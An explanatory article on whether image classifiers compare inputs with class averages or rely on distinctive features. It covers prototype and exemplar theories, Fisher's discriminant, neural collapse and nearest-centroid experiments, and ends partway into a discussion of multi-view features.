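# Do image classifiers learn average class prototypes or distinctive features?

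## What "average" and "distinctive" mean for an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and picks one label for it from a fixed list, such as cat, dog, truck and plane. Programmers collect labelled photographs, often millions of them, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels, so nobody writes the rule for "cat" by hand. Since about 2012, the program has usually been a deep neural network, which is a chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers called weights.

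Image classifiers label everyday photographs well, but it is still hard to say what they have learned about cats. They may have learned an average, meaning some summary of the cats in the training set, and label a new picture a cat if it is close to that summary. They may instead have learned distinctive features, which are properties that separate cats from the other classes, whether or not those properties are typical of cats or even visible to people. Or they may rely on many individual training cats, without any summary. "Average" and "distinctive" are loose words, and defining them changes part of the disagreement.

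### From photograph to label

To a computer, a colour photograph is a grid of numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), a lecture for a Stanford computer vision course, begins with a photograph of a cat that measures 800 by 600 pixels. Each pixel has three whole numbers between 0 and 255, so the photograph contains 1.44 million numbers. All the pixels change when the camera moves.

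A deep network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear step (such as setting negative results to zero) and passes the results to the next layer. Just before the final classification step, the network produces a much shorter list of numbers called the feature vector. In the widely used network ResNet-50, this list has 2,048 numbers, so each photograph can be represented as a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, called the feature space.

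The final step is the easy part. For each class the network holds one weight per feature and one extra number, the bias. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. The result is the class's logit, its raw score. With h for the feature vector, w for the cat weights and b for the cat bias:

cat logit = w·h + b

Li and colleagues work this through for a toy four-pixel image of a cat, with no layers between the pixels and the logits. The pixel values are 56, 231, 24 and 2; the cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0; and the cat bias is 1.1. These give a cat logit of −96.8. The dog logit is 437.9, so the classifier, whose weights are badly chosen, labels the cat as a dog.

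The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. In another example from the lecture, a cat picture has a logit of 3.2 for "cat" and logits of 5.1 and −1.7 for two wrong classes. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, which give probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. Training compares the 0.13 with the target of 1.00, computes a penalty (−log 0.13, or 2.04) and adjusts the weights in every layer to reduce the penalty.

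Only the differences between logits matter here, so adding 10 to all three doesn't change the probabilities. The penalty contains no term for what cats look like. It shrinks whenever the cat logit rises relative to the other logits, whatever the cause. The decision boundary between two classes is the surface in feature space where they have equal logits, and an example's margin is how far it lies on the correct side of that boundary.

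### Prototypes, exemplars and boundaries

Psychologists debated this question about people long before anyone asked it about networks. Accounts of the debate usually start with experiments by Posner and Keele (1968). Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, summarizes that line of work as showing that people learn a category's prototype, which they have never seen, better than the examples they trained on. Rosch and Mervis (1975) added that membership comes in degrees, so that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Both results fit prototype theory, which holds that the mind stores a single summary of a category, usually its mean, and compares new items with it. Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed the main rival, exemplar theory, which holds that the mind stores individual members of the category, called exemplars, and compares a new item with all of them. An exemplar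 model can handle a category like chairs, whose members differ so much that, as Mueller points out, an average may describe none of them well.

The two theories are close relatives on paper. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations*, write them in one notation, where similarity fades exponentially with squared distance. For a new item y and a category with mean m and stored members x:

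prototype similarity = exp(−distance(y, m)²)

exemplar similarity = the sum, over all members x, of exp(−β · distance(y, x)²)

The number β sets how fast similarity falls with distance. With a large β, only the nearest few exemplars count, while with a small β nearly the whole category does. In both models, the chance of answering "bird" rather than "plane" depends on the image's similarity to "bird" as a share of its total similarity to both categories.

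A third account does not rely on similarity. In *Comparing decision bound and exemplar models of categorization*, Maddox and Ashby (1993) suppose that a practised person has divided the space of possible percepts into regions, each linked to a response, and classifies a new object by the region it falls in. Examples helped set the boundaries, but the person need not consult them, or any average, afterwards. Maddox and Ashby fitted decision-bound and exemplar models to seven experiments, in some of which people sorted circles by their size and the tilt of a line inside them. When the best possible boundary between normally distributed categories was straight, the decision-bound model and the more flexible of the two exemplar models did about equally well. When it was curved, the decision-bound model did better than both exemplar models. Straight boundaries are therefore poor for telling the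 theories apart, which is a problem for studying neural networks because their last step draws only straight boundaries.

The accounts also differ on which members belong most strongly to a category. Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, describe this difference within a single feature space. Membership peaks at the mean in a prototype model and where members are most densely clustered in an exemplar model. In a linear decision-bound model, membership keeps rising along one direction, so extreme members rank above central ones.

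### Three claims about averages

"The network compares images with an average" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The claim that a network learns class averages can mean that it stores an average picture of each class (the picture claim). This looks nearly true for one kind of classifier, the linear classifier on raw pixels, which applies the weights-plus-bias step directly to the image. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Such a classifier therefore has 3,072 weights per class, which can be displayed as a small picture called a template. The ship template is largely blue, and the car template is reddish, presumably because red is the most common car colour in the collection. The horse template has two heads, as Johnson (2019)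 notes in his lecture slides, because some horses in the collection face left and others right, and the classifier has only one template for all of them.

The horse template is a good warning about averages, since no real horse has a head at each end, but it is weaker evidence for the picture claim than it seems. Training chose the weights to tell horses from nine other classes, and a plain average of the horse photographs would presumably also show a head at each end, so the template's appearance doesn't settle whether it shows an average horse or what distinguishes horses from the other classes. A deep network has no such template to print, because its final weights apply to features rather than pixels. Comparing photographs pixel by pixel would also be a bad method. Li and colleagues show three altered copies of a portrait, one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted,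 that are all exactly the same pixel distance from the original.

The feature-average claim concerns averages of feature vectors rather than pixels. The class mean for cats is the average of the feature vectors of all the training cats. (Pixel averages are class means too, but "class mean" alone will refer to feature vectors.) Any set of vectors has a mean, so the claim has content only if the mean describes the class, with cats lying close around it and far from the means of other classes. That can fail badly. As one of the hard cases for a linear classifier, Li and colleagues draw a class that fills a ring around the origin. The other class covers everything else, including the hole, which is where the ring's mean lies.

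The distance claim is that a class's score falls as an image moves away from the class mean. A network could satisfy the feature-average claim but not this one. For example, its cat images might cluster tightly around their mean in feature space, but because the cat logit is a weighted sum of features, it could keep rising as an image moves past the mean and out of the far side of the cluster.

### The nearest-mean rule is linear

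The simplest classifier built on averages is the nearest-mean rule, which assigns an image to the class whose mean is closest to its feature vector. It looks like a different kind of thing from weights and biases. It isn't. Write c for the cat mean and expand the squared distance:

‖h − c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 c·h + ‖c‖²

The first term on the right, the squared length of the input, is the same whichever class one is considering, so it cannot affect which distance is smallest. Drop it, divide by −2, and the smallest distance becomes the largest value of

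c·h − ½‖c‖²

This is a logit whose weights are the class mean and whose bias is minus half the mean's squared length. If c is the cat mean and d is the dog mean, the cat logit minus the dog logit is (c − d)·h − ½(‖c‖² − ‖d‖²), and the rule picks "cat" whenever this is above zero. So the weights are the difference of the two means, and the boundary is a flat surface halfway between them.

Only differences between logits affect a classifier's answers, so adding the same vector to every class's weights changes none of them. It is therefore useful to check whether a network's cat weights point in the same direction as the centred cat mean, which is the cat mean minus the average over all classes. Checking whether the weights equal the cat mean itself makes little sense.

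The last layer of any network can contain a nearest-mean classifier, but many other weights fit the same format, and training can produce those instead. This ambiguity shows in how researchers have described the same machinery. Inbar and Golan find network classifiers closest to the linear decision-bound model. Battleday and colleagues call the softmax layer equivalent to a simple Gaussian classifier, which is also how they describe a prototype model. Mueller thinks learning by error reduction might seem to favour prototypes, but takes pictures of what networks respond to as a hint that they are "somewhat exemplar-based".

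### Fur and ears

A small example shows how weights that separate two classes can part company with the averages. Suppose a network has just two features, amount of fur and pointedness of ears. The average cat scores 10 for fur and 3 for ears, the average dog 10 and 1. Cats and dogs are equally common, both are normally distributed, and they vary in the same way around their means, with this covariance matrix:

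[[4, 1], [1, 1]]

The 4 and the last 1 are the variances of fur and ears. The other two entries say that fur and ears go up together: within each species, furrier animals tend to have pointier ears. (Perhaps tufts of hair make ears look sharper.)

The nearest-mean rule's weights are the difference between the means, (10, 3) − (10, 1) = (0, 2). The rule gives fur no weight, which seems right because cats and dogs have the same amount of it on average. With the bias of −4, it labels an animal a cat when the ear score is above 2. Each mean is one standard deviation from that boundary, and the rule mislabels 15.9% of animals.

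Fisher's discriminant, which R. A. Fisher published in 1936, does better by multiplying the difference of the means by the inverse of the covariance matrix. If the classes are normal, equally common and share a covariance matrix, no other rule makes fewer errors. The inverse here is ⅓ × [[1, −1], [−1, 4]], and multiplying it by (0, 2) gives weights of (−0.67, 2.67). The error rate drops to 12.4%.

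Fur now counts against "cat", although cats have exactly as much of it as dogs, because thicker fur inflates the ear score. The nearest-mean rule classifies a shaggy animal with a fur score of 14 and an ear score of 2.5 as a cat, because 2.5 is above the rule's boundary of 2. But dogs with that much fur have an average ear score of about 2, and cats with that much fur average about 4, so this is probably a dog. Fisher's discriminant corrects for the fur by putting the boundary at an ear score of 3 when the fur score is 14. How pointed the ears are *for an animal with that much fur* separates the classes best. This combination is a distinctive feature even though fur alone doesn't separate the classes.

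The weights (−0.67, 2.67) don't show what a cat looks like, and the negative weight on fur doesn't mean that cats have little of it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, gave this warning to brain researchers, who had been reading classifier weights as maps of where in the brain a signal is. In their example, two channels record brain activity, and the two conditions differ only in the first channel. The best classifier still gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The second channel is nearly useless by itself (its correlation with the right answer is 0.04), but using it to cancel noise in the first raises the correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. Even the sign of a weight doesn't show whether a channel goes up or down with the condition.

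Haufe and colleagues distinguish filters, the weights that extract a signal, from patterns, which show how strongly the signal appears in each channel. To convert a filter to a pattern for a single score, they multiply the weights by the covariance of the whole data set. With cats and dogs pooled, that matrix is [[4, 1], [1, 2]], because the gap between the species adds to the spread in ears, and the product is (0, 4.67). The fur entry is zero, and the pattern points from the dog mean to the cat mean. The filter and pattern are sure to agree only when the features are uncorrelated, which is hardly ever true of brain data.

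Defenders of prototypes can fairly reply that Fisher's discriminant is itself a nearest-mean rule if distance is measured in units of the classes' own spread (the Mahalanobis distance). Battleday and colleagues count such models as prototype models. The average view can therefore accommodate Fisher's weights if it is free to choose the distance measure, but it then becomes a much weaker claim. Any flat boundary between two classes lies halfway between some pair of points, so every linear classifier counts as a prototype classifier unless the points must be the class means and the distance measure is fixed beforehand. From here on, "nearest-mean rule" means a rule that uses ordinary straight-line distance to the actual class means.

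The two-feature example took the features as given, but a deep network learns its own. Its earlier layers could in principle reshape the features until fur and ears no longer varied together and each class formed a round cloud. Fisher's weights would then point along the difference of the means, and the two rules would coincide. Whether the final weights look like averages therefore depends on how the earlier layers transform the features.

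The distance claim holds up less well. Suppose a cat has average fur but an ear score of 6, which puts it three units from the cat mean. The nearest-mean rule gives it a cat-minus-dog score of 8, compared with 2 for the perfectly average cat. This score is half the difference between the squared distances to the two means. Raising the ear score from 3 to 6 increases the squared distance to the cat mean from 0 to 9, but increases the squared distance to the dog mean from 4 to 25. A classifier can therefore assign every example to the class with the nearest average and still give its highest scores to examples far from that average.

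### Where the views make different predictions

The format of the last layer cannot show whether a classifier learns average prototypes or distinctive features, so the evidence has to come from how networks behave and arrange their features. In their simple forms, the views roughly imply the following.

| | Class averages | Distinctive features | Remembered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training order | Answers match the nearest-mean rule early and keep matching it | Any early match fades as training picks up finer differences | Common kinds of image come first, rare ones late and singly |
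| Internal geometry | One compact cluster per class; weights point along the centred mean | Classes on the right sides of the boundaries, in any shape | Several clumps per class; near neighbours matter more than the mean |
| Images made to maximise a logit | A typical member | Telltale parts, exaggerated or repeated | Something close to particular training images |
| Small changes to an image | The answer flips only as the image comes to resemble another class's average | A tiny change to a telltale pattern is enough | The answer flips easily near odd or isolated training images |
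| Atypical members | Low scores | High scores if the telltale property is strong | High scores if the training set held similar images |

Among these tests, early agreement with the nearest-mean rule is weak evidence that a classifier learns averages. In a space of 2,048 features, a class mean has 2,048 numbers, while the covariances that Fisher's discriminant needs have about 2.1 million, so a classifier that eventually learns distinctive combinations might well learn the averages first. Its behavior later in training is more informative.

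Neural collapse is the extreme case for internal geometry. It is a late-training state in which the feature vectors of each class converge to their mean and the classifier's weights align with the centred class means. Researchers also examine earlier layers with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a network's internal activations to test what those activations encode. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but its weights are filters in Haufe and colleagues' sense, so they are a bad guide to how the network represents a typical cat.

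Feature visualisation adjusts an image's pixels until a chosen unit or logit is as high as possible. If maximising the cat logit produced a strange, exaggerated cat, that would be evidence against the picture claim. It would be weaker evidence against the claim that the network learns averages in feature space, because a logit is a weighted sum that does not peak at the mean. Maximising it will overshoot the average cat even if the network's decisions follow the nearest-mean rule exactly.

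Much the same caution applies to adversarial examples, which are images deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier changes its answer. One explanation is that classifiers use non-robust features, patterns that predict the class on ordinary images but that a tiny change can reverse. This is hard to reconcile with a classifier that learns an average picture of a cat. It is easier to reconcile with one that learns an average in feature space, because a pixel change too small to see can still move the feature vector far enough to take it from near one class's mean to near another's.

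Atypical class members, such as hairless cats, perhaps offer the clearest contrast between these explanations, and people's typicality ratings can identify them independently of the network. If a hairless cat scores low because it lies far from the class mean, adding a few more hairless cats to a large training set should hardly help, because the mean will barely move. If the score depends on remembered examples, adding those few should raise it a great deal, and removing them should undo the gain. If the score depends on the ears, the missing fur may not lower it at all, and with weights like Fisher's may even raise it.

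## The case that classifiers compare images with class averages

Training usually continues after a network labels every training image correctly. The probability it gives the correct label never quite reaches 1, so there is always a small penalty left to reduce. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied the feature vectors in this late period. Many sets of final weights would have kept the labels right, but the networks in their experiments moved towards the state the paper calls neural collapse. This result is the best evidence for the view that classifiers compare images with class averages.

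### Four properties of neural collapse

C is the number of classes, μ_c is the mean of class c, and μ_G is the global mean, or the average over all classes. The centred class mean is m_c = μ_c − μ_G. Neural collapse has four properties, each a limit that training approaches.

First, the spread within each class disappears. Σ_W is the within-class covariance, the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training images:

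Σ_W → 0

Second, the centred means become equally long and equally spaced. For every pair of classes c and k:

‖m_c‖ − ‖m_k‖ → 0 and cos(m_c, m_k) → −1/(C − 1)

Third, each class's weights line up with its centred mean. Here ‖W‖ is the overall size of all the weights together and ‖M‖ the overall size of all the centred means:

w_c/‖W‖ − m_c/‖M‖ → 0

Fourth, the network's decisions become those of the nearest-mean rule:

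class with the largest w_c·h + b_c → class with the smallest ‖h − μ_c‖

The cosine of −1/(C − 1) follows from centring the class means, which makes them add up to zero. The squared length of their sum must then also be zero. If all C means have length L and every pair meets at the same angle θ, that squared length is C·L² + C(C − 1)·L²·cos θ, which is zero only when cos θ = −1/(C − 1). With three classes, the means point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees, and with 1,000 it is barely more than 90. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame. It places the cat mean exactly as far from the dog mean as from the truck mean, even though cats look more like dogs than like trucks.

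Nearest-mean decisions follow from equal lengths and aligned weights, provided the biases cancel the global mean. Suppose that w_c = α·m_c, with the same positive α for every class, and that b_c = −α·m_c·μ_G plus a constant that all classes share. Then the logit is

w_c·h + b_c = α·m_c·(h − μ_G) + constant

and the squared distance from the image to the class mean is

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2·m_c·(h − μ_G) + ‖m_c‖²

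The first and last terms on the right are the same for every class, the last because the centred means are equally long. The class with the smallest distance is therefore the class with the largest m_c·(h − μ_G), which is also the class with the largest logit. This argument applies to any h, so if the weights and biases have this form, the rule holds for every image, including new ones. Tight clusters alone would not guarantee this. Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, similarly notes that a low ratio of within-class to between-class scatter, a popular shortcut, does not establish that a network's decisions agree with the nearest mean.

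Papyan and colleagues also explain why the weights should align with the means once the clusters are tight and evenly spaced. Webb and Lowe showed in 1990 that, with squared error and fixed features, the best final layer multiplies the centred means by the inverse of the total covariance, which is the spread within classes plus the spread between them. When the spread within classes is zero and the means are evenly spaced, the inverse applies the same stretch to every direction in which the means differ, so the weights are proportional to the centred means. The best final layer is closely related to Fisher's discriminant, which gave fur a negative weight in the example of fur and ears because furrier cats also had pointier ears. If a network's earlier layers remove that variation, the final layer doesn't need to correct for it. Papyan and colleagues prove the same alignment for cross-entropy,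 the −log penalty, by building on a theorem about which classifier gradient descent approaches when the features are fixed.

### What the original experiments measured

Papyan and colleagues trained three common network designs, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, on seven image collections, ranging from MNIST's handwritten digits to ImageNet's photographs in 1,000 classes. They gave every class the same number of images and did not use data augmentation, the usual practice of showing the network shifted or mirrored copies. Training lasted 350 passes through the data (300 for ImageNet). They tried 25 learning rates for each pairing of design and collection (10 for ImageNet), training 480 networks in all. For each of the 21 pairings, they kept the network with the lowest final test error.

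They marked the start of the late period at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet, because mislabelled images can keep a network from reaching 100%. To measure spread, they compared the within-class covariance with the covariance of the class means. For spacing, they measured how much the lengths of the means varied and how far the cosines between them were from −1/(C − 1). For alignment, they scaled the weights and the centred means to the same overall size and measured the distance between them. All of these quantities fell during training. They needed a logarithmic scale to plot the spread, which kept shrinking well after the networks had stopped making training errors.

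They counted how often a network's answer on test images, which it had not trained on, differed from the class with the nearest training mean. This disagreement also fell towards zero. It is the paper's most direct evidence that classifiers compare images with class averages, because it concerns the networks' answers rather than geometry.

Papyan and colleagues suggest that collapse also helps networks classify new images. Test accuracy rose between the first epoch with no training errors and the last epoch in 18 of the 21 pairings, but the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, ResNet's accuracy fell from 65.41% to 64.45% and DenseNet's from 65.04% to 62.38%. The researchers also chose learning rates by test error in the last epoch, which favoured late gains. The gains that accompanied collapse could also have had another cause.

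The curves show that networks move toward collapse more clearly than they show how close the networks get. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives final numbers for ordinary cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The paper reports how many dimensions the class means effectively occupy. Evenly spaced means would fill 9 dimensions with ten classes and 99 with a hundred. The measured values are 8.6 and 57.1, so the ten-class network is close to even spacing and the hundred-class network is far from it. The paper also reports that the remaining spread within classes occupies about 22 effective dimensions on CIFAR-10 and 96 on CIFAR-100. This is weaker evidence against collapse than it sounds, because the measure depends on how many directions the spread covers and not on its size. A cloud that shrank a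 thousandfold without changing shape would get the same value.

Some researchers doubt that collapse extends far beyond the training set. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms it on training images but not on test images, and *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* disputes that it occurs in networks' feature layers.

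### Why training favours this state

Why should a penalty that contains nothing about averages produce them? Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, answer this for a simplified network. They assume that the earlier layers are flexible enough to put each training image anywhere in feature space. The feature vectors then become free variables, which training can adjust directly along with the final weights and biases. With H for all the feature vectors together, training minimises

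average of −log p(correct class) + (λ_W/2)·‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)·‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)·‖b‖²

The λ terms are weight decay, a standard penalty on large values. In real training, weight decay applies to the weights of every layer and not to the features. But small weights in the earlier layers also keep the features small, so the term for H is a reasonable approximation.

The spread within a class disappears because every image in the class has the same best location. With the weights and biases held fixed, the penalty for a cat image is a bowl-shaped function of its location h, with a single lowest point. This function depends only on the label, so its lowest point is the same for every cat image.

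That location is where the pull of the cross-entropy balances the cost of a long feature vector. With N training images, and p_k for the probability that the network gives to class k, setting the slope to zero gives

N·λ_H·h = w_cat − (p_1·w_1 + … + p_C·w_C)

The right-hand side is the cat weights minus a weighted average of all the classes' weights. When the wrong classes have equal probabilities and the weights of all classes add up to zero, it is a multiple of the cat weights, so the features align with the weights. The classes are evenly spaced because training penalizes long vectors, and pointing the classes as far from one another as possible keeps each class's logit above all the others with the smallest penalty.

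This argument is only a sketch, but Zhu and colleagues prove that if the classes are equally large and there are at least as many features as classes, every global minimum of the full penalty has this form. With more features than classes, training also can't get stuck in other local minima, because every other flat point is a saddle from which the penalty can still decrease. In their experiments, a small ResNet collapsed on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 under three quite different training algorithms, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one particular algorithm.

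Two of their other findings make the class mean look less like something a network learns about cats. Networks also collapse when the labels are random. Each "class" is then an arbitrary mixture of cats, trucks and planes, and its mean summarises only where the network has put those images. Zhu and colleagues also fixed the final weights in an evenly spaced arrangement before training, and these networks classified new images about as well as ordinary ones. The point for cats can therefore be chosen before the network has seen any, so it is more accurate to say that the earlier layers learn to send cats to that point than that the network averages its cats and compares new images with the result.

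Real networks cannot assign features to images freely, because two nearly identical photographs will usually get nearly identical features. Alqithami's review of the theory lists results both for and against full collapse. In one deeper version of the free-feature model, arrangements with fewer dimensions can do better than full collapse, but for certain ResNets and transformers with weight decay, the best solutions approach collapse as the networks get deeper.

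### Classifiers built on class means

Another way to test the average view is to force a network to classify with averages and see how well it performs. Wang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids*, removed the final layer of standard networks. They used clustering to divide each class into four groups and represented each group by its centroid, the mean feature vector of its images. They trained the remaining layers to place each image close to a centroid of its own class and far from those of other classes, and gave each image the label of the nearest centroid. Because the features changed during training, they updated the centroids by a small step after each batch of images.

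Comparing images with class averages did not reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 with centroids classified 95.78% of test images correctly, compared with 95.55% for the ordinary version. On ImageNet, the gain was between 0.24 and 0.32 percentage points for four network designs. Gains this small could come from chance differences between training runs.

The prototype theory assumes one average per class rather than four, so Wang and colleagues' tests with fewer centroids are also relevant. Using a ResNet-101 on ImageNet, they got 77.31% accuracy with one centroid per class, 77.54% with two, 77.68% with three and 77.80% with four, while the ordinary network scored 77.52%. A single average per class therefore works almost as well as the ordinary network, and letting a class have several typical forms raises accuracy slightly above it. They also tested something closer to an exemplar model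 by replacing each centroid of a ResNet-50 with the closest real training image for the last ten passes of training. Accuracy fell only from 76.49% to 76.37%.

All of these networks learned their features while using centroids, which may have made the features unusually suitable. In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) ran a better test for ordinary networks. They froze a conventionally trained ResNet-34 and replaced only its final layer with a nearest-centroid classifier that had five centroids per class. Accuracy did not change on MNIST and fell by half a percentage point on two harder datasets, STL10 and the 200 bird species of CUB-200. But two classifiers that each get about 79% of bird photographs right could still disagree on about 42% of them if they made their mistakes on different birds. The count of disagreements by Papyan and colleagues is better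 evidence of whether the two kinds of classifier give the same answers.

Koromilas and colleagues build prototypes into training by another route. They think that cross-entropy stops short of collapse because it leaves lengths loose: a network can shrink its final weights and stretch its features without changing any logit. So they drop the biases and scale every feature vector and every class's weights to length one, which puts them all on the surface of a sphere in many dimensions (a hypersphere). For two vectors u and v of length one,

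‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2·u·v

With this change, the logit is u·v divided by a constant. It is highest when the image is at the class's vector and falls steadily as the image moves away, whereas an ordinary logit keeps rising as the feature vector gets longer. On the hypersphere, the distance claim is therefore true by construction, provided that the class's vector is in the middle of the class.

Koromilas and colleagues tried two new penalties with these scaled vectors. One makes each class's vector pick out its own images from everything in the batch, and the other does the same but leaves other images of the same class out of the comparison. With the first, images ended up much closer to their class's vector. The average squared distance was 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.59 and 0.83 after ordinary training. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.4% to 76.7%.

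They also tested actual class means. Supervised contrastive learning trains features without class weights, by pulling together images that share a label and pushing the rest apart. Researchers normally then train a linear classifier on these features, but Koromilas and colleagues used the class means as the weights instead of training them. This matched the trained classifier's accuracy on three datasets and beat it by two percentage points on the fourth, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. To explain this, they prove that the contrastive penalty has the same minima as a penalty based on class means, and conclude that contrastive training moves towards class means throughout. That doesn't follow, because two penalties can share their minima and lead training there by different paths, but the accuracy results don't depend on the explanation.

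The table gives the percentage of test images that each kind of classifier labels correctly.

| Experiment | Ordinary final layer | Averages or prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: ImageNet, ResNet-101, one centroid per class | 77.52 | 77.31 |
| Wang and colleagues: the same, four centroids per class | 77.52 | 77.80 |
| Boubekki and Clemmensen: STL10, frozen network, five centroids per class | 86.1 | 85.6 |
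| Boubekki and Clemmensen: CUB-200, frozen network, five centroids per class | 79.1 | 78.6 |
| Koromilas and colleagues: ImageNet, one learned prototype per class | 75.4 | 76.7 |
| Koromilas and colleagues: ImageNet, class means after contrastive training | 75.1 | 75.1 |

These results show that class averages are good enough to classify with, once the earlier layers have arranged the features well. An ordinary network may still use a different rule, since many rules would probably work on well-arranged features.

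### Are the final weights prototypes already?

Boubekki and Clemmensen make a bolder claim, proving a theorem that ordinary convolutional image classifiers already are prototype models, with each class's final-layer weights as its prototype. If the theorem meant what it seems to mean, neural collapse would hardly be needed as evidence that classifiers compare images with class averages.

The proof is short. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet produces one feature vector for each region of the image, and the network averages these to get h. Taking a weighted sum of an average gives the same result as averaging the weighted sums. So with R regions and h_r for the feature vector of region r,

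cat logit = w·h = (1/R)·(w·h_1 + … + w·h_R)

Boubekki and Clemmensen call w a prototype and w·h_r its similarity to a region, so the network fits their definition of a prototype model. The bias doesn't affect the argument.

The equation is true, and it lets a researcher colour in the regions of a photograph that raise the cat logit. But it holds for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. It would also hold for Fisher's weights in the example of fur and ears, and those weights don't describe a typical cat. The equation therefore can't distinguish a network that uses averages from one that uses distinctive features. The claim that classifiers compare images with class averages also requires the weights to be close to the class in question.

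Boubekki and Clemmensen found that a class's weights are not especially close to the feature vectors of its own images. In their ResNet-34, the average cosine between the two was 0.48 on MNIST, 0.46 on STL10 and 0.51 on CUB-200. With the actual class mean in place of the weights, the averages were 0.88, 0.79 and 0.93. They conclude that the weights show which side of the space a class lies on but do not point to the class itself.

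This comparison is slightly biased against the average view, because neural collapse predicts alignment with the centred means, and these feature vectors are not centred. They are similar even across classes, with the mean of one class having an average cosine of 0.32 to 0.47 with the images of other classes. A rough calculation, which treats the classes as evenly spaced, suggests that weights pointing exactly along the centred means would have cosines of about 0.67 on MNIST, 0.51 on STL10 and 0.65 on CUB-200 with their own images. The STL10 network comes close to this value, but the other two fall well short, so centring explains only part of the gap.

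### The weights are differences from the global mean

Even under complete collapse, the cat weights align with the cat mean minus the overall mean, so they leave out anything that cats share with the average training image.

Add trucks and planes to the cats and dogs of the earlier example, and give both of them zero for fur and zero for ears. The class means are (10, 3) for cats, (10, 1) for dogs and (0, 0) for the two vehicles, and if the classes are equally common, the global mean is (5, 1). The centred cat mean is (5, 2). Fur now counts in favour of "cat", because half of the classes have none. Replace the vehicles with wolves and foxes that are as furry as the cats, and the fur entry becomes zero. The cats haven't changed, but their weights have, because the weights describe how cats differ from whatever else is in the training set. (Even the first training step pushes the weights in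 this direction if the network starts by giving every class the same probability.)

Subtracting the global mean doesn't change any of the classifier's predictions, so at this layer the two views describe the same weights. A collapsed classifier compares images with class averages, using only the differences between those averages.

The features retain almost nothing about an image except its class. In a fully collapsed network with ten classes, nine numbers are enough to locate any training image in feature space, and a tabby and a hairless cat share the same point. The earlier layers must already have separated both cats from the dogs, but the class means and final weights don't show which properties of the photographs those layers used.

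## The case that classifiers look for distinctive features

The view that classifiers look for distinctive features is mainly about a network's earlier layers. These layers could detect whole cats, only their ears, or even the sofas cats tend to sit on. On this view, they learn whatever separates the classes, and once that is enough to get the labels right, they learn little more about cats.

### What the training penalty rewards

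The cross-entropy penalty depends only on the differences between logits. With z for the logits, the cat logit's lead over the dog logit is

z_cat − z_dog = (w_cat − w_dog)·h + (b_cat − b_dog)

A feature with the same value in every image always adds the same amount to this lead, so it can't help tell cats from dogs, and the biases could add that amount instead. This holds exactly only if the feature never varies. In the earlier example, fur had the same average in cats and dogs but varied from animal to animal, and Fisher's discriminant used it to correct the ear score. To get weight, a feature has to help tell the classes apart, and being typical of cats isn't enough for that.

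The reward also shrinks as the network improves. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that lower the penalty. With only two classes, the step from a cat image is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to "cat". This factor scales the changes in every layer, including the early ones that compute the features. It is 0.5 when the two logits are equal. Once ears alone have put the cat logit 5 ahead, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller, and the network would have to learn whiskers, paws and tails from these smaller steps.

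This doesn't prove that networks use only the ears. Weight decay favours using several features if the network already computes them. Suppose that pointed ears and whiskers both have the value 1 in cats and 0 in dogs. To get a lead of 5, the network needs a weight of 5 on ears alone, which gives a squared weight of 25, or a weight of 2.5 on each feature, which gives squared weights totalling 12.5. The best solution may therefore use more of the cat's features than the trained network does, so whether networks learn them also depends on how training proceeds.

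### Several sufficient features per class

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* that image collections often have a "multi-view" structure, in which each class has several features, any one of which would be enough to recognise it. For example, a car can be recognised by its wheels, headlights or windows alone. Most photographs of cars show all of these, but a photograph from the front may hide the wheels.

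Their thought experiment has two classes, such as cars and cats, with two features each. Cars have wheels and headlights, and cats have ears and eyes. In each class, 80% of images contain both of the class's features at full strength, 10% contain only the first, and 10% contain only the second. Every image also contains one feature of the other class at a tenth of full strength, since a headlight can look a little like a cat's eye.

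Early in training, a network quickly learns one feature per class, perhaps wheels for cars and ears for cats. Its random starting weights determine whether it learns wheels or headlights. These features are enough to classify 90% of the training images correctly, and those images then barely change the weights. The other 10% are too few for the network to learn new features from, so it memorises them by their random noise. The trained network is 100% accurate on the training images and 90% accurate on new ones.

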